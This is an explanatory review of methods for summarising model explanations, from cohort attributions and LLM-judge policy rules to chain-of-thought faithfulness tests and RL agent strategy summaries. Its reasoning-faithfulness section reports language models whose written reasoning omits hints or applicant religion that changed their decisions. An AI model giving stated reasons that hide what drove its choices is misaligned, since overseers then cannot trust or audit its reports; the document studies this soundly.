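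The researchers tested the method on six datasets and two types of neural network. On spectrographic data from coffee beans, for example, the explanations for Robusta concentrated on high peaks, while those for Arabica combined lower peaks with dips. They note that this is consistent with known differences between the two.

| Dataset | Convolutional network | Network with added memory |
|---|---|---|
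| Heartbeats (ECG200) | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Hand movements (GunPoint) | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Coffee | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Engine noise (FordA) | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Noisier engine recordings (FordB) | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Artificial patterns (CBF) | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The scores are for the strongest of four levels of merging. Each is the average R² of the local explanations for the selected cases, which measures how well each weighted sum fits the classifier's outputs near its own case. L2GTX fits those sums before merging, so merging can affect the score only by changing which cases the algorithm selects. The scores barely changed between levels, and Mekonnen and colleagues conclude that merging keeps the summary faithful to the classifier, but the scores would stay about the same even if merging made the summary useless.

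Merging too much could reintroduce the problems of averaging. If half the cases in a group had a peak at time 20 and half at time 80, the summary would show a peak at 50 ± 30, although no case had a peak at 50. The large standard deviation would be a warning sign, but a better test would be to use the summary to predict the classifier's decisions on new recordings, because this would measure its fidelity directly.

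The budget was also generous. It equalled the number of cases sampled per class, so with two classes L2GTX could keep half the cases it had explained. The paper did not test the summaries on users.

### When does a cohort summary work better?

A cohort summary is more accurate than a global one when explanations differ more between groups than within them. Suppose that all the +4 scores in the first example belong to first-time borrowers and all the −4 scores to people who have borrowed before. The global mean of 0 is wrong by 4 in every case, while the two cohort means are exactly right. For any grouping:

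total variance = variance between cohort means + average variance within cohorts

Each term is weighted by cohort size. For these borrowers, the total variance is 16, all of it between the cohorts. If an analyst had instead grouped them by whether they were born on an odd or even date, both cohort means would probably be close to 0 and nearly all the variance would remain within the cohorts, so the summary would be twice as long and no more accurate. Dividing the data into many small cohorts also has the drawback that each mean depends on only a few cases.

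In dialogue, the same words can have different significance depending on what the speaker is doing. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that detects chatbots posing as customers. It labels each part of a message with a dialogue act, such as stating which area a hotel should be in. For each act, it combines attributions from the training data into lists of phrases that suggest a human or an AI. When a new message arrives, EMMM retrieves the lists for the acts in that message.

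For example, when customers state their travel needs, "any recommendations?" suggests an AI, while "my wife" suggests a human. A global list contains the most influential phrases from all the conversations, and many of these phrases have nothing to do with the message in question.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two kinds of list by measuring how much their top phrases (up to 20) affected the detector's predictions for individual messages. The lists based on dialogue acts had a larger effect for both datasets, for human and AI predictions, and with both methods of combining attributions. All differences were statistically significant (p < 0.05).

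The cohort lists have an advantage partly because they are more likely to contain phrases that occur in the message, and a phrase that is absent cannot affect the prediction. This helps someone reviewing a single message. But the advantage doesn't show that the cohort lists describe the detector better as a whole, or that they would help a reviewer predict its next decisions.

The paper also reports a survey in which 13 people each compared explanations for four samples. They preferred EMMM's full report to a list of attribution scores in 69% of the 52 responses. The report included highlighted words and a plain-language explanation as well as the cohort summary, and no participant saw a version with a global summary instead. The clearer presentation could therefore account for the entire preference.

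## How are written rationales merged into a statement of policy?

A system built on a language model can explain its decisions in writing, and an organisation with thousands of these rationales may want to condense them into a single policy statement. Unlike a SHAP value, a written rationale is itself text the model generates. If the rationales omit the factor that decided the cases, a summary of them will omit it too.

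### How often do stated reasons match the decision?

One way to find out is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it. If the model switches to that answer, its reasoning should mention the hint:

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

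*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites 2025 results from Chen and colleagues, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched 10,276 answers and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%.

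The higher figures do not show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, but Young's hints were more explicit than the earlier ones, the criterion for acknowledging them was broader, and the hosted model may have changed. The result also depends on how the answers are marked. The 69.7% figure came from marking by Claude Sonnet 4, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three other language models gave 82.6% for the same cases. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the 12 models under Claude's marking, with 68.3%, but first under the other method, with 98.9%.

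Anyone summarising rationales also has to decide which text to keep. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93% and 0%. An organisation that stored only the final answers would lose most of these acknowledgements.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to tests of this kind. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that checking for particular words can mislead when the reasoning mentions a hint that did not influence it.

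Ordinary details can have the same effect as planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models pairs of applications for loans, jobs and university places that differed in one respect. They looked for differences that shifted decisions but that the model cited in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, it refused one version because of the debt-to-income ratio and approved the other because good credit outweighed the same ratio. Merging these two rationales would produce a policy about debt and credit that didn't mention religion.

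Stated reasons are still informative on average. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict its decision on a similar case. They measured the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

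If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's explanations of its own decisions helped more than explanations by other models that had made the same decisions, even when the other models were stronger.

But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The wording of an explanation may not reveal that it is misleading, so *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on features of the model's internal computation instead.

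### A rule for one decision

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for merging written rationales, with checks during the process. The paper applies it to judges, which here are language models that label text as harmful or harmless. Many judges can output only a label, so a second language model has to write the reasons. Mayne and colleagues' results suggest that these reasons will be less informative than those a model gives for its own decisions.

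The first half of the method, CLoVE (contrastive local verifiable explanations), explains one label. In the paper's example, a user asks, "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" and the judge wrongly labels the question harmful. CLoVE then takes three steps:

1. The second model argues for each possible label and reduces each argument to a few short concepts.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the judge towards each label. "Cut off" counted towards harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" towards harmless.
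3. A language model decides whether those words support each concept. CLoVE discards the concepts that they do not support.

The result is a rule: "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry". The DESPITE part lists the arguments for the other label. A developer can use these arguments to work out how to correct the judge, in this case by adding an exception for cooking to its instructions.

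The third step makes the rule more trustworthy than an unchecked rationale because it ties the concepts to words that affected the judge. It does not test whether the concepts themselves affect the outcome, although the paper describes them as causally sufficient to change it. LIME removes words and reruns the judge, but CLoVE never does the same with a whole concept, for instance by rewriting the question so that it has nothing to do with cooking. The check also seems lenient, since it is hard to see how "fish" and "cooking" support "genuine inquiry".

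The check can remove a concept but cannot add one. If a judge of loan applications reacts to the word "Hindu", LIME might find the word, but the rule would not include religion unless the second model had proposed it as a reason.

### Merging the rules

The second half of the method, GloVE (global verifiable explanations), combines the rules for many texts in a graph. Concepts that support "harmful" go in one group and concepts that support "harmless" in another. Within each rule, an arrow runs from every BECAUSE concept to every DESPITE concept, so the fish rule contributes four arrows. GloVE then repeats the following steps:

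1. Find a cluster of concepts with similar meanings that support the same label.
2. Ask a language model for several possible names for the cluster.
3. Use FactReasoner, a program that estimates whether one statement follows from another, to compare each concept with each name. Choose the name that follows from the most concepts with a probability of at least t.
4. Replace those concepts with the name and redirect their arrows to it. Any other concepts in the cluster stay as they are.

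Suppose a cluster contains "stabbing a neighbour", "beating a prisoner" and "kicking a dog". The name "violence against people" follows from the first two, but "violence" follows from all three, so GloVE prefers "violence". "Upsetting content" might do just as well. FactReasoner guards against wrong names, but nothing in this step penalises names that are too vague. The concept "cutting off heads" could easily join the same cluster because it no longer mentions fish.

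After the last round, GloVE turns each remaining concept and its arrows into a rule, such as "harmful IF violence DESPITE culinary context, fictional setting". This rule applies to a text that contains violence and at least one of the two contexts. A concept without arrows becomes a rule with no DESPITE part.

As a result, a violent request without such context does not match the rule, even though it is presumably a clearer case of harm and most readers would assume the rule covered it.

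Gajcin and colleagues prove that merging preserves every connection in the original graph. Merging can also create new connections. If the stabbing appeared only in fiction and the cutting off of heads only in cooking, the merged rule would cover a stabbing in a culinary context, which the judge may never have seen. A second guarantee, about how well the original concepts support the final ones, weakens with more merging because it includes the factor tᴺ, where N is the number of rounds. If t were 0.9, this factor would fall to about 0.35 after ten rounds.

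### How closely do the merged rules match the judge?

The researchers tested GloVE on two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, with seven datasets. They compared it with GELPE, an earlier method that builds a decision tree from the words that matter in individual decisions. The table shows each method's fidelity.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | LlamaGuard: GloVE | LlamaGuard: GELPE |
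|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88% | 61% | 93% | 97% |
| BeaverTails | 71% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| HarmBench | 98% | 34% | 97% | 99% |
| OpenAIMod | 83% | 71% | 57% | 68% |
| SafeRLHF | 84% | 56% | 70% | 61% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95% | 22% | 97% | 99% |
| XSTest | 74% | 52% | 60% | 63% |

GloVE matched or beat GELPE on every dataset for Granite Guardian, but GELPE had higher fidelity on five of the seven for LlamaGuard. Some of that lead is misleading. On XSTest, GELPE agreed with LlamaGuard in 63% of cases, but its F1 score was 0.08, against 0.66 for GloVE. The F1 score measures how well a summary identifies one of the two labels. A summary can get such a result by giving nearly every text the same label.

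The highest figures in the table are the least informative. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a policy of "everything is harmful" would agree with a competent judge almost every time. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, like the one about fish, and GloVE scored only 74% and 60% on it.

Gajcin and colleagues also ran GloVE without the FactReasoner check. For Granite Guardian, fidelity fell from 88% to 5% on AgentHarm and from 99% to 0% on SimpleSafetyTests. The paper's text reports a decrease on all seven datasets, but its table shows a rise on HarmBench, from 93% to 100%. For LlamaGuard, fidelity fell from 77% to 32% on SafeRLHF and from 75% to 57% on BeaverTails, but rose from 57% to 69% on XSTest and from 56% to 73% on OpenAIMod. The gain on OpenAIMod is of little use because the F1 score on that dataset dropped to zero.

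The small differences may mean nothing, because results can vary by nine points between experiments: the complete method scored 83% for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod in the main experiment and 74% in this one. The larger drops suggest that the check sometimes prevents very bad merges.

Another experiment tested whether the rules and the judges still labeled reworded texts correctly. Pasting unrelated material around the OpenAIMod texts lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the accuracy of GloVE's rules rose by four. The paper counts this as robustness, but it is a defect in an explanation, because the rules no longer described what the judge did. A developer who read only the rules would not learn that padding a text could make the judge mislabel it.

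### Can people use the merged rules?

The researchers recruited 18 colleagues and gave one group GloVE's rules and the other GELPE's. Each person predicted how the judge would label ten prompts from XSTest. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which was not a statistically significant difference. If the groups were the same size, the gap is about two predictions out of 90. Participants rated GloVE higher for satisfaction, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (p = 0.04), and with several ratings compared, one such result could be due to chance. Nobody made predictions without rules, so the study cannot show whether either set helped.

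Gajcin and colleagues conclude that GloVE's explanations are highly faithful but that people struggled to understand them. This is plausible, because fidelity measures how closely the rules match the system when software applies them. A person has to remember the rules, decide whether a prompt counts as "violence", and choose between rules that conflict, so even a faithful policy may not help anyone predict what the system will do.

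But the study is weak evidence for this, because fidelity on XSTest was not high. Someone who applied GloVE's rules perfectly would be right about 74% of the time for Granite Guardian and 60% for LlamaGuard. The participants fell 14 points short of the rules if they were predicting Granite Guardian, and did exactly as well as the rules allowed if they were predicting LlamaGuard. SafeRLHF with Granite Guardian would have been a better test, since GloVE's fidelity there was 84% and GELPE's was 56%. If people had still done equally well with both, the problem would clearly have been comprehension.

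### Merging formal rules

Merging is easier to check when the local explanations are formal rules about numbers and categories. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts with one rule for each decision and repeatedly merges the sets of rules that cover the most similar cases.

When two rules lead to the same decision, GLocalX joins them. Suppose the lender's agent refused one applicant under the rule "ratio above 40% and less than two years in the job" and another under the rule "ratio above 45%". GLocalX keeps the wider range for the ratio and drops the job condition, because only one rule has it. The new rule, "ratio above 40%", also covers an applicant with a ratio of 42% and ten years in the same job, whom neither original rule covered.

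When rules conflict, GLocalX keeps the one with higher fidelity and narrows the other to reduce the overlap. It accepts a merge only if the merge does not worsen a score that rewards fidelity and short rules. GloVE has no equivalent test. FactReasoner checks whether a new name follows from the old concepts, but not whether the merged rules still predict the judge's decisions.

In one experiment, GLocalX explained a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that used the COMPAS dataset to predict whether defendants would reoffend. GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules to six, with a fidelity of 87%. Pooling all the local rules gave only 66%, because rules that fit the cases they explained gave wrong answers for others. A single decision tree trained to imitate the forest reached 91%, but it contained 452 rules.

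Short formal rules can still confuse a reader. One of the six rules in the paper's worked example predicts that men under 45 with at least four previous offences will not reoffend. The rule's meaning is clear, but a reader would have to examine the forest to tell whether it behaves this way or someone has swapped the labels.

Other methods combine words with formal models. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart) uses a language model to identify concepts that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, then fits a regression to relate those concepts to the preferences of people or language-model judges. Because the regression learns from actual choices, a concept that sounds important but predicts nothing should get little weight. *GIFT*, which explains image classifiers, finds changes to individual images that alter the classifier's decision,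 describes the changes in words, and combines the descriptions into a global explanation.

### What goes wrong in a freely written summary?

The simplest approach is to give a language model all the rationales and ask it to write the policy. Nothing ensures that the policy matches the decisions, or even the rationales. Even with only six decisions, Topaz's summary praised Claude for logic that had counted against it. The best evidence on larger collections comes from summaries of other texts, such as opinions, meetings and books.

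Summaries tend to leave out uncommon views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on as many as 1,000 written opinions. A trained grader scored from 0 to 1 how well each summary represented each opinion. On a question about tariffs, the opinions of people who thought their view differed from most Americans' scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else's. Opinions that software had identified as unusual also scored about 0.03 lower on average. When the researchers divided the opinions at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. The grader's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with people's own ratings, but random errors would not consistently favour common views.

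The summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving, possibly because a hundred opinions already contain most of the common views. For a policy summary, the uncommon reasons may matter more. If only one rationale in 1,000 reveals a misread payslip, readers of a summary that leaves it out won't see the fault.

Summaries can lose details even when the collection is much smaller. In *MSRS* (2025), people checked summaries by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, both now old models, which had been given exactly the right documents. Of the summaries based on stories, 40% lacked several minor details, as did 60% of those based on meetings. The meeting summaries also missed major points. GPT-5 scored higher on an automatic measure of quality, with 81 against 70 for stories and 61 against 54 for meetings.

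Language models also add information when they summarize. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found that 95% of faithfulness errors in summaries of book-length texts were extrinsic, meaning that the summary introduced information from outside the text. Statements that directly contradicted the source were rare. An invented condition in a policy could be hard to notice because no rationale would contradict it.

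Some invented details make a summary more precise than its source. In an example from *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), the model Kimi summarised a paper about similarities in the writing styles of language models. Kimi reported that the similarity was strongest between GPT and Claude, but the paper had not singled out any pair. A policy summary could likewise state that a lender refuses ratios above 45% when the rationales only describe the ratios as "too high".

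Other statements are too general. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, had people evaluate more than 700 points from summaries of several documents. Most errors were failures to follow instructions or points that were too generic. For example, "The system considers the applicant's finances" is true of almost any lender and would not help anyone predict a decision.

One remedy is to control the model's input. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) classifies the opinions first, then gives the model a small sample with the same mix of views. The paper reports that the summaries then reflect the diversity of opinions more accurately. This method would not reliably preserve very rare reasons. A random sample of 100 rationales has only a one in ten chance of including a reason that appears once in 1,000, so a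 developer who cares about rare faults should deliberately include unusual cases.

Another remedy is to check both that the texts support the summary and that the summary covers the texts. *In your own words* (2026) does this for themes that software finds in survey answers. To test whether the themes were present, people and a language model separately marked 100 answers for each of 24 themes. Their median agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also looked for themes that the software had missed. A developer could treat each sentence of a policy as a theme, count the rationales that support it, and then look for rationales that no sentence covers.

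These checks only compare the summary with the rationales. A policy based on Claude Sonnet 4's loan rationales could pass both checks and still barely mention religion. Arcuschin and colleagues discovered religion's influence by changing the applications and rerunning the model.

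## How is the strategy of an agent summarised?

A language model that judges texts handles each one separately, so a developer can collect its rationales and merge them. An agent that plays a game or drives a car is harder to summarise because each decision changes the situation in which it makes the next one. A single action may make sense only as part of a plan. In Pacman, where the player eats pills in a maze while ghosts chase it, an agent may wait beside a power pill until the ghosts are close, because the pill lets Pacman eat them for only a short time. The waiting can look like a mistake to someone who sees only one frame.

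Most of an agent's decisions are routine. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. A random sample of that hour would show little about what the car does when someone steps into the road.

The agents in this research mostly learned by trial and error. Unlike agents built on language models, they don't write down any reasons, so a summary has to come from their behaviour or from the numbers they calculate.

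The most useful of these numbers are value estimates. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards, such as points in a game, and learns which actions lead to more of them. Many such agents calculate a Q-value for each action they could take in the current situation, or state. The Q-value estimates the total reward if the agent takes that action and then follows its usual policy:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

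Here, s is the state, a is the action, and r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and an action brings 10 points immediately, none at the next step and 50 at the one after, its Q-value is 10 + 0.81 × 50 = 50.5. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value.

### Choosing the important moments

HIGHLIGHTS, the method that Amir and Amir introduced, uses Q-values to choose clips for a short video. It treats a moment as important if the best and worst available actions differ greatly in value:

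I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose a Pacman agent passes through five moments, in this order, and the summary has room for two.

| Moment | Best action | Second best | Worst | Best − worst | Best − second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty corridor | 52 | 50 | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Ghost close, one way out | 57 | 2 | 2 | 55 | 55 |
| 3. Power pill within reach | 95 | 60 | 55 | 40 | 35 |
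| 4. Ghost close, two ways out | 62 | 61 | 2 | 60 | 1 |
| 5. Another empty corridor | 53 | 50 | 50 | 3 | 3 |

HIGHLIGHTS starts with moments 1 and 2. Moment 3 then replaces moment 1, the less important of the two, and moment 4 replaces moment 3. The final summary contains moments 2 and 4, which both show Pacman escaping from a ghost.

A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV makes summaries more diverse. It compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new moment is more important. Moment 3 is more like moment 1, the empty corridor, than moment 2, the ghost chase, so it still replaces moment 1. But moment 4, another ghost chase, now replaces moment 2, so the summary keeps the power pill.

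Viewers need some context to understand an action, so each clip in the experiments showed 40 consecutive states. A summary had five clips.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Their average scores were 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose the one they wanted to play on their behalf, earning a ten-cent bonus for each correct choice.

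In the first experiment, which had 40 participants, the odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading about the weakest and strongest agents, probably because the strongest took more risks early on.

The second experiment had 48 participants. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only in the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Its summary of the weaker agent included a clip of a ghost catching Pacman, which many participants mentioned.

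Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, they compared the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games more accurately from HIGHLIGHTS summaries than from random clips, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people who see a short summary don't know what it leaves out.

HIGHLIGHTS also depends on the agent's own estimates. An agent that hasn't learned that ghosts are dangerous might give every move near a ghost a similar value. The summary could then omit the moments that would expose this fault.

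Actions that the agent never takes cause another problem. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) used a version of Pacman with nine joystick actions, some of which have the same effect. The agents largely ignored some actions, so the Q-values for those actions could be arbitrarily low. The paper therefore measured importance as the gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions.

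In the table, this measure would select moments 2 and 3. Moment 4 would come last because Pacman has two good escape routes, even though the wrong move would probably be fatal. The measure also fails if an agent gives equivalent actions the same value. If "left" and "up-left" were both worth 57 at moment 2, the gap would be zero.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes criteria other than importance for choosing moments, such as how often the agent visits a situation and how confident it is there. Confident decisions could indicate what the agent does well, and indecisive ones its limitations.

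### Comparing agents by their disagreements

Two agents can behave identically in important moments and differ elsewhere. Suppose two Pacman agents are equally good at escaping ghosts and using power pills, but one often takes the worse direction in empty corridors. If it loses two or three points each time and does this 400 times in a game, it loses about 1,000 points, nearly the difference between the two best agents in Amir and Amir's experiments. HIGHLIGHTS would probably still choose similar clips for both agents and leave the corridors out.

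Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, address this with a method called DISAGREEMENTS, which builds one summary from two agents:

1. One agent plays, and at each state the program checks which action the other agent would take.
2. When the two differ, the other agent plays on from that state for a few steps.
3. The program records the result, returns to the point of disagreement and lets the original player continue.
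4. The agents swap roles and the process starts again, because the agent that plays determines which situations arise.

The program then ranks the disagreements by how far apart the agents end up:

importance = |V(last state of one agent) − V(last state of the other)|

V is the sum of both agents' estimates of how good a state is, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agents disagree about whether to overtake on the left or the right but soon reach the same position, the importance is zero.

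This measure is better for finding mistakes than for finding differences in priorities. Suppose both agents value one final state at 0.8 and the other at 0.4. Their values sum to 1.6 and 0.8, so the importance is 0.8. Now suppose each agent values the state it reached at 0.8 and the state the other reached at 0.4. Both sums are 1.2, so the importance is zero even though the agents' priorities differ.

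Amitai and Amir's experiments fit this pattern. In the first, 74 people compared agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. In all three comparisons, participants who saw disagreements identified the better agent significantly more often than those who saw HIGHLIGHTS. Some of those who saw HIGHLIGHTS thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed the frog jumping back and forth between logs.

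In the second experiment, 45 people watched agents with different priorities drive on a motorway and judged which agent showed a trait more strongly. For one pair of agents, people did significantly better with disagreements than with HIGHLIGHTS, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question about the other pair, people did somewhat worse with disagreements, but not significantly.

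The format may also have helped, since DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents on the same screen, while HIGHLIGHTS showed them in separate videos. Nobody tested HIGHLIGHTS with the two agents side by side in the same situations.

### Adding local explanations to the clips

A clip shows what an agent does but not why. Two studies added local explanations to the clips and measured how much the clips and the explanations each helped.

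Huber and colleagues trained Pacman agents with different rewards and made four kinds of video of them. The videos showed moments chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, with or without saliency maps, which are attribution maps laid over the game screen. Participants compared the performance of pairs of agents and answered questions about individual agents' strategies.

People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips did better on both tasks and were more satisfied with the summaries. The saliency maps usually made no significant difference, though some evidence suggested that they helped people recognise what information an agent relied on. The benefit therefore came mainly from the choice of moments, the global part of the explanation.

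The saliency maps may have been too hard to read in a video. The videos ran at 30 frames a second and the agents made a new decision every four frames, so viewers had to take in more than seven decisions a second. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) had already questioned whether saliency maps explain the behaviour of such agents. Researchers often used the maps for this purpose, but hardly anyone had tested whether their interpretations were correct.

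Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the maps with bar charts of expected rewards. Their agents learned a separate Q-value for each type of reward and added these together to choose an action:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The sum runs over the types of reward, c. Suppose a driving agent values speeding up at 12 (9 for speed and 3 for changing lanes) and moving right at 10 (2 for speed and 8 for being in the right-hand lane). It therefore speeds up, and the bars show that it does so mainly because it expects a reward for speed.

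The researchers ran one experiment on motorway driving, with 127 participants, and another on Pacman, with 159. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions, which showed either random or HIGHLIGHTS moments, as either videos or still images with the bars. Participants then had to say which of two rewards, such as speed or the right-hand lane, mattered more to an agent, or whether it was indifferent between them.

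The bars significantly improved accuracy in both experiments. Without them, HIGHLIGHTS did better than random moments in Pacman but not in driving. With them, HIGHLIGHTS was not significantly better than random moments overall. The table shows how often people were right about two agents whose priorities were hard to tell apart.

| Condition | Driving agent that slightly preferred speed | Pacman agent that slightly preferred ghosts |
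|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 18% | 12% |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 26% | 30% |
| Random moments with bars | 44% | 20% |
| HIGHLIGHTS with bars | 55% | 31% |

For the driving agent, adding bars raised accuracy by 26 to 29 percentage points, while HIGHLIGHTS raised it by 8 to 11. For the Pacman agent, bars added at most 8 points and HIGHLIGHTS added 11 to 18. Combining the two gave the highest score for both agents, but the margins were small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

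Most of the benefit here came from the local part, the reverse of what Huber and colleagues found. One reason is that participants had to rank rewards, and the bars nearly gave them the answer by showing the rewards that the agent expected. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that this may have left HIGHLIGHTS little to add. The comparison is also imperfect, because everyone who saw bars saw still images and everyone else saw videos.

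Reward decomposition also requires the developer to build separate Q-values into the agent before training it, whereas a saliency map can explain an agent that already exists. Decomposition works only if the rewards divide into types that people understand.

### Describing a strategy in words

Even a good selection of clips leaves viewers to work out the pattern themselves. Video summaries also don't suit every agent. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* gives personal assistants as an example.

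In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) use a language model to describe the pattern instead. Their method, SySLLM, first turns each observation and action into a text note, such as that the agent is facing a locked door and moves forward. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, then receives the notes from many games (50 for most agents) and describes the agent's goals and habits. If the notes are too long to process at once, the model summarises them in parts and then combines the summaries.

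The language model's answers vary, so SySLLM generates several summaries. It converts each summary into a vector that represents its meaning, averages the vectors, and ranks the summaries by distance from the average. It selects one from the middle of the ranking, because summaries close to the average tend to be too general and distant ones too specific. This step compares the summaries only with one another, so a mistake that most of them share would go undetected.

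One summary described an agent with a narrow field of view as following the right-hand wall until it met an obstacle. A viewer would have to watch several clips to notice this habit. Developers can also check some statements against the records. For example, according to another summary, an agent that had to unlock a door usually needed 15 to 25 steps, and its average over 500 games was 20.25.

For each of eight agents, the researchers asked three graduate students in reinforcement learning to watch a two-minute video and write their own summary. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of the students' points. The students accepted 84% of SySLLM's points, with half credit for partial matches. They all rejected a statement that one agent frequently checked for walls around it.

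This is good evidence that the summaries describe behaviour accurately, but weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the students also saw only the behaviour and could not tell which factors had produced it.

A study of 192 people then compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. After watching a longer video of an agent, 75.5% preferred SySLLM's written summary. But when participants had to match a summary to one of three videos of different agents, their accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats. For the agent with the narrow view, people who read the text were more confident but not significantly more accurate.

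Some participants may have trusted the text too much. One wrote that the agent seemed to turn at random in the video and that "The summary explains why." But the language model had no access to the agent's internal calculations, so any reason it gave was an inference from the records. In an earlier version of the paper, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), another participant called the text objective and their own reading of the video subjective, although the text was also an interpretation, made by the language model.

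### Using a decision tree to guide the words

A language model is less likely to invent reasons if it receives a model of how the agent decides. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, provide this with a decision tree, which reaches an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the tree to imitate the agent. The training data include states that the tree reaches when it acts for itself, so that it learns what the agent would do after the tree has made a mistake.
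2. For the action that needs explaining, follow the tree from its first question to the action and record the answers.
3. Give this path to a language model and ask for an explanation in plain English.

The whole tree is a global surrogate for the agent, but each explanation covers only one action. The path through the tree for that action can still reveal part of the strategy. In one test, an engineer robot had to explore rooms and clear rubble so that a medic could reach victims. A "search" version explored every room before clearing anything, while a "rescue" version cleared rubble as soon as it found it. Both might move east from the same position, but the search robot's path consisted mostly of questions about unexplored rooms, while the rescue robot's path included questions about rubble.

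The researchers had written the robots' rules themselves, so they knew the correct explanations. The table shows how often GPT-4 named the right strategy in ambiguous situations like this one. Each figure is based on 20 explanations.

| Information given to GPT-4 | Rescue strategy | Search strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 90% |
| Sample of the robot's states and actions | 60% | 0% |
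| Neither | 70% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that a robot on a rescue mission would put rescue first, so its success with the rescue strategy was partly luck. A similar assumption could make a summary wrong for any agent whose behaviour differs from what its task suggests.

The path is less useful for predicting what comes after the current action. When a rescue robot was about to reach its immediate goal, GPT-4 predicted the next action correctly 40% of the time when given the path and 75% of the time when given the sample of states and actions. The path included the questions that led to the current action, but the next action often depended on other questions.

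The researchers also asked 29 people to predict a robot's next action before and after reading an explanation. With explanations based on the path, the odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with explanations based on the sample, and 18 times as high as with a simple template that listed the rules on the path. Taken at face value, these ratios suggest that the other two kinds of explanation were worse than no explanation.

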